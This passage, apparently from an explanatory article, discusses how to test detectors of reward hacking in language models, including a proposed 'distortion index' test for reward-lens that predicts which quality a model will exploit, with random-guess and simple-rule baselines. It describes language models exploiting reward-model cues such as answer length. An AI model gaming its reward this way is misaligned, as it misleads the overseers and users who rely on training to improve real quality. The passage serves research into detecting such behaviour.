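They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore a misranked pair when the worse response scores below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Calculating either this measure or reward variance requires samples from the language model, so a fixed diagnostic set alone is not enough.

All these results measure how much a language model improves, not which cue it exploits. Training with a reward model could give good results on nine tests while making every answer twice as long. To test a hacking detector, a researcher has to measure the flagged cues before and after training, as well as overall quality.

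### The test that Nadaf proposes

Nadaf proposed a test of this kind for reward-lens but had not run it. The test uses a "distortion index", which is supposed to predict where a reward model is open to hacking. The researcher leaves one quality out of the reward model's evaluation, uses the index to predict which quality a language model will hack, then trains a language model against the reward model to see whether the prediction was right.

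This would be much stronger evidence than an accuracy figure, because the prediction is made before the result is known and could be wrong. But the index needs to be compared with more than random guessing. If there are six qualities, a random guess is right one time in six, and two correct predictions in two independent runs would happen by chance only 1 time in 36. A simpler rule, always naming the quality that was left out, might be right every time without any measurement of the reward model. Only the runs in which the index and this rule disagree can show that the index adds anything.

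The test also needs more than one language model, and a run with nothing left out to measure false alarms. If the index depends only on the reward model, it will make the same prediction for a language model that often produces the cue and for one that never does. The rubric experiments suggest that those two would behave differently. Computing time limits how many combinations a team can try, since those experiments took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. A team could first run best-of-N for every quality and several language models, write down the index's predictions, and save full training for the cases where the index and the simpler rule point to different qualities.
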